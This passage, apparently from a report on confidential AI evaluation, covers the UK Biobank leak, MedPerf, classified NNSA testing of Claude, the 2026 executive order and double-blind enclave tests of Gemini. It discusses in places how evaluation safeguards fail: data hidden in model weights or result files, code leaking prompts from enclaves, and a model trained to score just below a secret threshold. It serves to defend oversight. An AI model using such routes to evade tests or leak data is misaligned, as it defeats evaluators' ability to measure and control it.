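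Safe data did better, since UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without the participant's help, although The Guardian's test suggests that someone who knew a participant well might be able to. Safe projects may also have worked as intended, because the committee didn't find that the hospitals' projects were improper. But approving a project doesn't restrain someone who has no part in it, and once that person had logged in, the records were protected only by a promise.

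### Closing the gap

UK Biobank suspended its platform on April 23 and told researchers to expect it back in early May. In November, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, reported that the platform would reopen in stages, with stricter vetting of researchers and institutions, more active monitoring and tougher penalties. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a December 16 session on the reopening and what researchers can take off the new platform. Thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong therefore lost access for more than six months.

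The most important change is that people or software will check files before they leave the platform. UK Biobank estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 360 of the 28,582 researchers it had to notify when it closed the platform. It has been buying an automated system instead. Its committee expected the decision-making part to be ready between April and June 2027, with people checking files until then.

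Output checking doesn't seem enough to make a repeat of the April incident impossible, though the committee expects it to. Someone with a borrowed account could still photograph the screen or disguise records as ordinary results. Output checking also does nothing about copies that researchers already have. Around 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before August 2024, and about 700 institutions hadn't confirmed that they had deleted theirs when their agreements ended. UK Biobank can audit institutions, but its own monitoring missed the Xianyu listings, and an audit may not find a copy that someone has forgotten or hidden.

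### MedPerf's tests in hospitals

MedPerf addresses a problem closer to an AI evaluator's. A company has a trained model that, for example, outlines tumours on brain scans, and hospitals want to know how well it works on their patients. The hospitals can't share the scans, and the company may not want to share the model.

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, launched MedPerf in 2023. Patient scans stay at each hospital and the model is sent to them, which MLCommons calls federated evaluation. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes each benchmark as a set of software containers that prepare the data, run reference models and calculate scores. An administrator has to approve the benchmark before anyone uses it. Each hospital then runs the containers on its own computers and shares the scores. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) report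 in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* that MedPerf's largest early trial tested 41 models at 32 sites on six continents.

This arrangement protects the scans better than the model, since a hospital that runs the model on its own computers may be able to copy it. The company could keep the model on its servers and offer an API, but then the hospitals would have to send their scans to the company.

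In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that is meant to hide both the patients' scans and the model being tested. According to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026), the test runs on Google's servers, inside secure enclaves on Intel processors and Nvidia H100 graphics chips, which encrypt the contents of memory. Before the software can use any patient data, the hardware has to provide attestation, a signed statement that it is running the approved code. The hospitals, the other participants and Google shouldn't then be able to see the scans or the model.

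The chips have to decrypt the model to use it, so its safety depends on the hardware having no serious flaws. It also depends on the approved code, because attestation can confirm which program is running but not whether that program is harmless. If the code that calculates the scores also copied part of a scan into the results, the enclave would still run it. Someone still has to read the code before approving it and check what it outputs.

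Researchers are using the system to test brain-tumour models on private MRI scans from several countries. One model was 95% accurate at one institution and only 63% accurate at another. A combined score could easily have hidden this gap. If 900 of 1,000 scans had come from the first institution and the rest from the second, the model would have scored 91.8% overall. Mitchell doesn't say how many scans there were or how the researchers measured accuracy, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The result shows that private tests at several sites are useful, but not that the enclave would withstand an attack. Mitchell reports no attempt to break into it.

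In this version of the mutual privacy problem, the hospital is the evaluator and the company is the developer. But a tumour model is easier to test privately than a chatbot, because software can score the model by comparing its outline of a tumour with an expert's, so nobody outside the hospital has to read the output. The company also has a good reason to cooperate, since it needs evidence from hospitals to sell its product.

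### When the result is a trained model

Some health researchers want to take a model they have trained on patients' records out of the secure environment. Output checkers find a model much harder to assess than a table. They can count the people behind each figure in a table and block figures based on too few, but a model may consist of millions of numbers, none of which belongs to a particular patient.

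Some models contain records in plain form. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by looking up the most similar past cases, so its file has to include those cases. Other models may unintentionally memorise parts of their training data. UK Biobank's committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them.

A model can reveal something about a person without reproducing their record. Models are often more confident about cases they trained on than about similar new ones, so someone who already has a person's details can enter them and use the model's confidence to guess whether that person was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. If everyone in the data had HIV, correctly guessing that a person was in it reveals their diagnosis.

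A dishonest researcher could also use a model to smuggle data out. A model with one million parameters, small by modern standards, takes up 4 MB at four bytes per parameter. That is eight bytes for each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants, enough to record 64 yes-or-no facts about each person. Ordinary training wouldn't store the facts so neatly, but the researcher could write them directly into the model file, and a checker would see only a long list of numbers.

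GRAIMATTER, a UK project that published draft recommendations in 2022, proposed testing models with simulated attacks, including membership inference, before releasing them. This is sensible, but if the attacks fail, the checker learns only that those particular attacks don't work, and whoever gets the model can keep trying new ones for years.

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which gives researchers access to data from long-running population studies, has avoided the problem by refusing to release any models. In December 2025, researchers could ask to bring a model into its research environment but not take one out, because the weights might contain participants' data. By May 2026, UK LLC had banned bringing models in as well. Researchers can still use AI methods inside the environment, with approval. In its policy, UK LLC cites public concerns about data security, disclosure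 and bias, but doesn't explain why it added the ban on imports. It expects to relax that ban as it understands the risks better.

The December rules could have allowed something like a MedPerf test, in which a researcher brings in an outside model, runs it on private data and takes out only the scores, but the May rules prevent it. A ban on exports alone would already have stopped models trained on the records from leaving, so the import ban seems to give up a lot for a benefit that UK LLC hasn't explained. One possible benefit is protection from malicious code, since some model files can run code when a user opens them.

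An AI evaluation can raise the same problem if it involves fine-tuning. If an evaluator fine-tunes a developer's model on secret questions, the new version may memorise them, so the developer shouldn't keep it. The developer has a similar worry about probes, small models that evaluators train on a larger model's internal activations, for example to detect when it is lying. An evaluator who keeps a probe may also be keeping information about the developer's model. The two sides should agree before the test on who will delete what.

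### Adapting the methods for AI audits

An evaluator could use mock questions the way OpenSAFELY uses dummy data. For a hacking test, these might be harmless programs in the same file format as the real ones. The developer could then read the test software, run it and confirm that it doesn't copy the weights, without seeing a real question. OpenMined's PySyft software uses mock assets for a similar purpose. The mock questions should provoke some awkward behaviour, such as refusals, very long replies and failed tool calls. Otherwise, the software may break during the real test.

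After both sides approve the software, they need to know that the same version runs on the real model. An evaluator could fix the version of every software library, as OpenSAFELY does, and also use an enclave to check the code before the code receives any data, as MedPerf can.

A public log of runs would reveal more than a register of projects. It could list the evaluator, the date, the number of runs and an arbitrary code for the model version. This could expose selective reporting, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, without revealing any test questions. If a developer objected that an entry would reveal the existence of an unreleased model, the entry could stay sealed until the model's release.

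OpenSAFELY's rule on publishing code wouldn't work for a secret test. The code for a health study reveals how researchers define an illness, which is harmless, but an evaluator's code may contain the prompts and marking rules. Even a list of the files it opens could reveal which weapons the test covers. OpenSAFELY's 12-month delay would suit a test that the evaluator plans to use only once, provided the questions aren't dangerous. For other tests, an independent reviewer could read the code in private, though the public would then have to trust the reviewer.

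UK Biobank's experience is a good argument for checking every file before it leaves the controlled system. This should take much less work for an AI audit, which might involve a dozen evaluators instead of 28,582 researchers, although long transcripts take more time to check than tables. Neither side should give the other a copy of its material if access on a controlled system is enough, because the side that shares a copy may never be able to confirm that it was deleted.

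OpenSAFELY also relies on totals and averages being enough for its researchers. They usually are, because one patient's record rarely settles a medical question. But in a safety evaluation, a single reply can be the most important finding, and scores alone can mislead, as GPT-5.5's flag count did on ExploitGym. Evaluators therefore need a secure place to read the model's individual replies, even if they can take away only the scores and a few checked quotations.

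## Government tests with classified questions

US officials who give classified information to people without security clearances can go to prison, so an agency that tests AI models with classified questions can't send the questions through an ordinary API, even under a perfect zero-retention agreement. It has to bring the model onto an isolated network, much as MedPerf sends models to hospitals, and have people with clearances run the test there. This protects the questions fairly well, but the agency then has the harder problem of deciding how much it can tell the developer about the results.

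### Testing Claude for nuclear risks

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Its staff tried to get the models to give information that could help someone misuse nuclear technology. Anthropic couldn't do this well alone, because some of the facts needed to judge whether an answer is dangerous are classified.

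The NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Claude ran in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, a summary of a WIRED article, adds that the environment was an Amazon cloud system the Energy Department already used.

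An isolated network can't call a commercial API, so a copy of Claude presumably had to run inside it. That kept the NNSA's prompts out of Anthropic's logs, but Anthropic had to trust the server operator with the model's weights. Amazon already hosted Claude for commercial customers, which probably made this easier for Anthropic to accept. A developer without such a host might have to choose between giving the agency a copy of its model and refusing the test.

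Anthropic later published an account of the work but did not publish Claude's results from the NNSA's tests. The account describes a safeguard that resulted from those tests.

### A classifier built without real data

After a year of testing, the two sides began building a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Neither could give the other its real data. The NNSA had to keep its nuclear knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They worked around this in four steps:

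1. The NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, based on examples from the NNSA, and ran them through the classifier.
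4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier before repeating the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and it labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

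Those figures also show that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole test, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is 0.73. In a test of 300 prompts, the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of about 220 harmful ones and made no mistakes on the other 80 or so.

Eighty prompts is a small sample for estimating a false-alarm rate. A classifier with a perfect score on them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. Even a much lower rate could matter in real use, where dangerous conversations are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 conversations on nuclear topics were dangerous, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag nine or ten of those along with about 100 harmless ones.

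The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic started using it on a percentage of Claude's traffic, flagging some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This result is encouraging, but nobody can calculate a miss rate for real traffic without knowing how many dangerous conversations it contains.

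The test also can't show whether the NNSA's list was complete. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used the NNSA's material both to train the classifier and to test it. If the NNSA left out a dangerous subject because it was too secret even to hint at, that subject would be missing from both the training and the test, and the score would be just as high. The NNSA could check this by running the classifier on classified prompts inside its own network and telling Anthropic only the miss rate.

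Even so, the NNSA turned secret knowledge into something an AI company could use. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### The June 2026 executive order

In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers often gave it models with some or all safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

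A month later, President Trump gave intelligence and security agencies a larger role. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA conducts electronic spying and protects military networks. Its director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

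Developers don't have to supply anything, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. The shorter period also leaves companies less time to fix any problems found in testing.

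Developers also have no right to see the results, which the agencies share "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can't refuse the label even though it can refuse to hand over its model, and that the label depends on a benchmark the company can't see or contest. His objection may matter less for closed models, because if the prompts are classified, the NSA can't send them to a developer's API. It needs a copy of the model in a secure environment, and usually the developer's help to get one.

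The agencies also had to write a framework for how developers take part, including rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. The White House said they finished on time, but it didn't publish the framework. Sources told Axios that it requires high-security storage, limits on which employees can use a model, and detailed logs of who uses it. The White House reportedly encouraged companies to send versions close to the ones they plan to release. Testing these versions makes the results more relevant to the public, though changes are harder to make that late.

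The framework leaves out open-weight models. The NSA could test these privately, but only after their release, when nobody can recall them.

It isn't clear how much testing has happened under the order. In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with developers but didn't say whether any had provided an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He also said the agency wanted access to all the models and would "take advantage of that". The agency was already trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos, partly to see how well they could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

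The NSA may therefore want to use a model for hacking while also judging whether the model's hacking ability is dangerous. A developer would reasonably want to know whether the NSA could use a model in its operations after receiving it for testing. The order calls for restrictions on use, but the framework that contains the details has not been published.

### Acting on a verdict without the reasons

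Suppose a classified benchmark has 200 tasks and the NSA tells a developer only that its model crossed the threshold. The developer gets one yes-or-no answer instead of a mark for each task. This makes it very hard to work out the benchmark's contents from repeated submissions, so the NSA can keep using the same tasks. But the developer doesn't know whether the model is good at attacking web browsers, power stations or something else, so it can't easily make a targeted fix. It could instead delay the release, offer the model to fewer customers or block a wide range of cybersecurity requests, including many harmless ones.

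It would also struggle to tell whether the verdict was wrong. As with FrontierMath, errors in the tasks could go unnoticed for a long time, especially since a classified benchmark will probably have even fewer independent readers. The testers may also fail to bring out an unfamiliar model's full capabilities. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, which should help if they can see what went wrong.

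On June 12, ten days after the order, the government banned foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. No classified test was involved, but Anthropic had to act without a detailed explanation. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

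The government hadn't published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official gave a different account, blaming the directive on the company's unwillingness to address the government's concerns.

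The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers. Once Anthropic could review the evidence with the government and Amazon, it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and took this as a sign that the concern was exaggerated. The government lifted the ban on June 30, after 18 days.

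Seeing the evidence therefore let Anthropic fix the problem and dispute how serious it was. Even though Anthropic had a precise description of the technique, its new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than before. A developer that knew only that its model had failed would probably have to block many more. If the evidence had come from a classified test, most of Anthropic's staff might never have been allowed to see it.

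The government could give some of the developer's staff security clearances. They could then read the tasks the model failed, but they couldn't explain those tasks to colleagues without clearances, who might have to change the model without knowing why. The US also generally grants clearances only to citizens, and AI companies employ many people from other countries.

Writing indicators that can be shared, as the NNSA did, reaches more of the people who need them. But the NNSA had been testing for a year before work on the classifier began, and the 2026 order allows at most 30 days with each model. So an agency would need to prepare indicators for whole categories of attack in advance, then tell the developer which categories its model did well in.

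The agency could also report how serious a problem is without revealing the question. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale for jailbreaks with four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. They didn't design it for classified tests, but a developer would learn much more from four scores than from a bare verdict, and the agency could withhold any score that revealed too much. Secure enclaves could hide the questions from a developer without the need for an isolated government network, but the developer still wouldn't get an explanation of the result.

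Government testers don't always face this problem. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year in which American and British government teams tested its systems at various stages of development and helped the company improve its safeguards. An agency could therefore save classified questions for subjects that can't be tested without them, and use questions it can discuss for everything else.

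### What the public can check

The public learns less from these tests than the developer does. Most of what outsiders know about the NNSA's work comes from Anthropic, which could choose what to publish. An agency can be a more independent source, and CAISI had published evaluations of Chinese models, including findings of security flaws in DeepSeek's. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to the White House, arguing that publishing results helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe models. He accepted that the NSA's expertise is needed and asked for publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

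The secrecy of the framework has attracted more criticism. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and said the government can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that secrecy could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft that companies outside the process couldn't read, and critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, feared this would give the insiders a head start.

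In response, a White House official told Axios that the administration doesn't have to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone and that it was talking to "many more" companies than those three (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit in the dispute, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026), and a coalition from the left and right called for publication. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

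The government has good reasons to keep the questions and the threshold secret. Published questions could help attackers, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it during the test. Neither reason seems to apply to rules about who may use a model, how long the government keeps it and what the developer hears afterwards. The US research data centers publish a handbook of such rules while keeping some of their numerical limits confidential. The White House could do the same, since the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

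## From a 2024 trial to the double-blind test of a Gemini model

The NNSA could keep its questions secret because it tested Claude on a network it trusted. Most evaluators have no such network, and few developers would send their weights to one. A secure enclave may solve this problem, because even the computer's operator isn't meant to be able to read its contents. If the evaluator and the developer can't read them either, the model can be tested there without the evaluator seeing the weights or the developer seeing the questions. This is called a double-blind evaluation.

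### How an enclave proves what it is running

Anyone who rents a computer risks the owner reading their data, or running a different program from the one requested and sending back false results. An enclave addresses both risks, and relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues point out that this protection fails if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates.

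The processor creates a new key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in main memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk. A technician who copied the memory or removed the disk would get only scrambled data.

AI models usually run on a graphics chip, or GPU. According to Nvidia's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, the H100 encrypts data on its way to and from the main processor but not in its own memory, so the weights and questions are unencrypted there during a test. A hardware firewall blocks unauthorised access. Nvidia considers this memory, which is in the same package as the chip, safe from "everyday physical attack tools", but a well-equipped attacker might have better tools.

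The enclave also has to show which software it is running. Before each layer of software starts, the layer below calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The chip signs a report containing all the fingerprints, and this report is the attestation. An evaluator about to send its questions would:

1. check that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate;
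2. check that the report includes a random number the evaluator has just supplied, which shows that it isn't an old report;
3. compare each fingerprint with the one expected for the software it has agreed to trust;
4. encrypt the questions using a public key in the report, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.

The last step stops someone from showing the evaluator a genuine report from one machine and collecting the questions on another.

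Because a fingerprint doesn't reveal what a program does, the evaluator also needs the source code and a way to confirm that this code produced the program with that fingerprint. Two people who build a program from the same source often get slightly different files, for example because the build records the date. A reproducible build removes such differences, so everyone gets the same file and the same fingerprint. The evaluator can build the program and compare fingerprints, or rely on someone it trusts to do so. If the operator has substituted another program, one honest person can expose the substitution by building the original and publishing the mismatch.

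Nobody outside the manufacturer can do this for the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, because their source is secret, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. But every customer's chips run the same code, so the cloud operator can't alter it to target one evaluator, and users can refuse a chip that runs an outdated version.

Attestation also can't make badly designed software safe. An ordinary operating system may let an administrator log in remotely, who could then change the program after the chip has signed its fingerprint. An enclave therefore has to turn off remote login and restrict outgoing messages. Mistakes are easy to make. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues in an AI service that WhatsApp runs in enclaves, eight of them serious. In one, the service loaded some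 configuration files after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run other code without changing the fingerprint.

### Two millionaires and one computer

The protections described so far protect one user from the computer's owner. An evaluation has two users, who also want to keep secrets from each other. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave can help with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have.

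One millionaire rents an enclave and loads a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program and check the attestation, then send in their bank balances. The one who rented the enclave can turn it off but can't see any more than the other can.

The answer still reveals something. A millionaire with $10 million who learns that the other is richer knows that the other has more than $10 million. If the first could keep running the program with invented balances, each answer would halve the remaining range, and 30 runs would find any balance up to $1 billion to the nearest dollar. An enclave can't prevent this if both sides approve every run. Nor can it prevent scores from revealing information in the same way when an evaluator keeps releasing them for slightly different sets of questions.

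The millionaires can trust the program because it is short and they can both read it. An AI evaluation needs more code, and some of it may be secret. The developer supplies inference code, which uses the weights to turn a prompt into a reply and may reveal how the model is built. The evaluator's grading code may reveal what the test is looking for. If either side lets the other's code run next to its own secrets without reading it first, that code might copy the secrets out of the enclave.

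### Mock assets, approvals and redactions

OpenMined's PySyft is a free software library that manages this exchange. As with OpenSAFELY's dummy data, each side can write and test its code on a mock asset, a made-up model or test set in the same format as the other side's real one. If the model has a standard chat interface, the two sides can skip this step and agree on the interface instead.

To check secret code, Trask and colleagues rely on the fact that even the most advanced language models mostly add and multiply large arrays of numbers, using functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. The trade secret is in how the developer combines these functions. The developer can therefore black out parts of its code, while a tool called syft-restrict checks that those parts use only functions on an agreed list, which would allow adding two arrays but not opening a network connection. The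 evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden parts can't send its questions anywhere, without knowing what they calculate. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The two sides agree to run a test, and each gathers its code and private material.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave, with PySyft inside it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its attestation and check it.
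4. They exchange mock assets if they need them.
5. Each uploads its code, with any redactions, and its real weights or questions.
6. Each reads the other's code, with evidence that the redacted parts keep to the list, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as agreed in advance.

The real questions are already in the enclave by the sixth step, so both sides depend on PySyft to reject any code they haven't both approved. This makes PySyft's fingerprint one of the most important.

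The list of permitted functions doesn't fully solve the problem, because hidden code may still be able to smuggle data out in the result, which has to leave the enclave. A whole-number score between 0 and 200 carries less than one byte of information, so an evaluator couldn't steal much of a model that way. A long text file could carry far more, much as "results" files carried participants' records out of UK Biobank. The two sides should agree on the exact format and size of the result, and the developer should make sure the evaluator's code can read the model's replies but not its weights.

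### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined first tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used no confidential material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that OpenAI had made public, instead of one of its own. In place of a confidential test, the Institute used five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers.

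Each organisation kept its material and a mock version of it on its own server. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The enclave then received the real model and questions over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

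With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, put the run at "under two hours", which is consistent but much less precise.

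Half an hour is a short time to approve code, especially if it can then run thousands of questions, but the people approving this code had nothing at stake. A security team would probably take much longer to approve code that would run next to the weights of an unreleased Claude model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list the time each organisation needed for internal approval as one way of judging the trial, but don't give a figure.

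The trial also exposed some things that a real test might need to hide. Beers and Toner note that Anthropic could read the Institute's evaluation code and that the researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture. The researcher could also import any outside software library. After the tampered release of LiteLLM, this looks risky, because two organisations can both approve a library that neither has read. An enclave that blocks outgoing connections would at least stop a tampered library from sending stolen keys or questions to an attacker.

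OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial fell short of the main goal of having two organisations protect material that was actually confidential.

### The 2026 pilots with Gemini

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that did involve confidential material (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit. The second was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own unreleased prompts to see whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

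AVERI took its prompts from a reserve set in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the consortium behind MedPerf. No model had ever processed the reserve prompts. Those in the pilot covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had bound the suppliers of the prompts to secrecy. It hadn't shared the prompts widely even with the working groups that defined the benchmark's hazards, and those groups included people from AVERI.

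The test ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single H100. Google loaded the weights and the software that runs the model into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts and sent them to the enclave, where the model answered them. AVERI then decrypted the replies, and its staff graded them.

| Material | AVERI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Couldn't see them | Supplied them |
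| Prompts | Encrypted and supplied them | Couldn't see them |
| Replies | Decrypted and graded them | Couldn't see them |
| Software that runs the model | Could inspect only part of it | Supplied it |

The table shows what the arrangement was designed to do. OpenMined describes the Singapore test in the same terms, with the weights hidden from the Institute and the prompts and replies hidden from Google DeepMind.

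Grading the replies at AVERI kept them away from hosted judges and their logs. But it also meant that the replies left the enclave, whereas only overall scores leave it in the general design that Trask and colleagues propose. Once AVERI had decrypted the replies, the enclave no longer protected them, and keeping any dangerous ones safe depended on the security of AVERI's own computers. Google had little reason to object, because anyone could already get replies from this model through its public API, but a developer might object if the model were unreleased. A grading model inside the enclave could keep the replies there, but AVERI would then need another way to check the grades, such as reading a small sample in a secure room.

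Google and OpenMined both call the model "frontier class", which is a generous description. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* report, the company made the smaller models in the series by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. By March 2026, five months before the announcement, Google had published results for a successor in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026). The pilots were still an important step beyond the 2024 trial, because the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were a real trade secret, unlike GPT-2's, and the prompts were also secret.

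Outsiders can't learn much about the Gemini model's safety from the double-blind test, because Trask and colleagues give neither the scores nor the number of prompts. Isaac and colleagues present double-blind tests as a way to produce scores that people can trust, but nobody can compare AVERI's result with one from an ordinary test.

Such a comparison would also help show whether Google loaded the same model that it sells. AVERI could run some public prompts both in the enclave and through the API. If the replies were very different, Google would have to explain why. Attestation doesn't prove that the models are the same, because a developer could load different weights into genuine software. Beers and Toner list protection against swapping models as a possible future feature.

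It isn't clear whether MLCommons can put the prompts back in reserve. A model has now processed them, but if the enclave worked, no developer has seen them. If MLCommons trusts the enclave enough, it could use the same prompts to test other companies' models, provided those companies also agree to a double-blind test.

### What AVERI had to trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the AVERI pilot. The most serious, which AVERI knew about and accepted, is that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code. The plan had been to run the model using only parts from open-source libraries, but replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. The list of permitted functions couldn't cover those parts either.

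The model can't answer an encrypted prompt, so AVERI's prompts had to pass through Google's software in readable form. Unread code in that software may have had no way to send them out, but AVERI was relying on the rest of the enclave's software to block network connections. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. A program that uses these sockets can usually open a network connection too, unless something prevents it.

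The attestation covered Google's software for running the model, which did give AVERI some protection. If AVERI kept the signed report and Google later let an independent reviewer read the code, the reviewer could confirm that it was the code used in the test. This could deter deliberate cheating, but only if Google expected such a review.

Another weakness is that outsiders can't reproduce Google's builds. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the fingerprints users should expect, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build also uses a private signing key, so nobody else can build the system and get the same fingerprint. AVERI could read the source code but had to trust Google and its validator that the enclave's system was built from it.

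The security company CENSUS independently examined the hardware and firmware of the same family of Google machines, with Intel processors and H100s, in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*. It found that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but that the attestation included firmware whose source wasn't available. Users therefore get a fingerprint of that firmware but have no way to find out what code it represents.

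In the pilot, Google's service also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI depended on the company it was testing to confirm that the enclave was genuine. Ideally, each side would check the chip's signature itself.

Google was therefore the developer, the cloud host and the verifier, which weakens the main security argument. Trask and colleagues reason that a cloud provider would need the chip manufacturer's help to break into an enclave, and that the two are unlikely to work together against a customer. That is reassuring when the provider has no interest in the data, but AVERI was trying to hide its prompts from the provider. Google might not have needed help from Intel or Nvidia, since it had supplied code that AVERI couldn't read and ran the service that checked the enclave. It also had physical access to the machine, and researchers have broken into some enclaves that way.

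Nothing suggests that Google did any of this. The pilot still gave AVERI much better protection than an API with a promise of zero retention. A prompt sent to an API can end up in a log because someone chose the wrong setting, whereas someone at Google would probably have had to deliberately build a way to get prompts out of the enclave, or leave a serious flaw in the software. It is reasonable to think that Google was very unlikely to see the prompts by accident, though the claim by Isaac and colleagues that it "cannot see" them is too strong.

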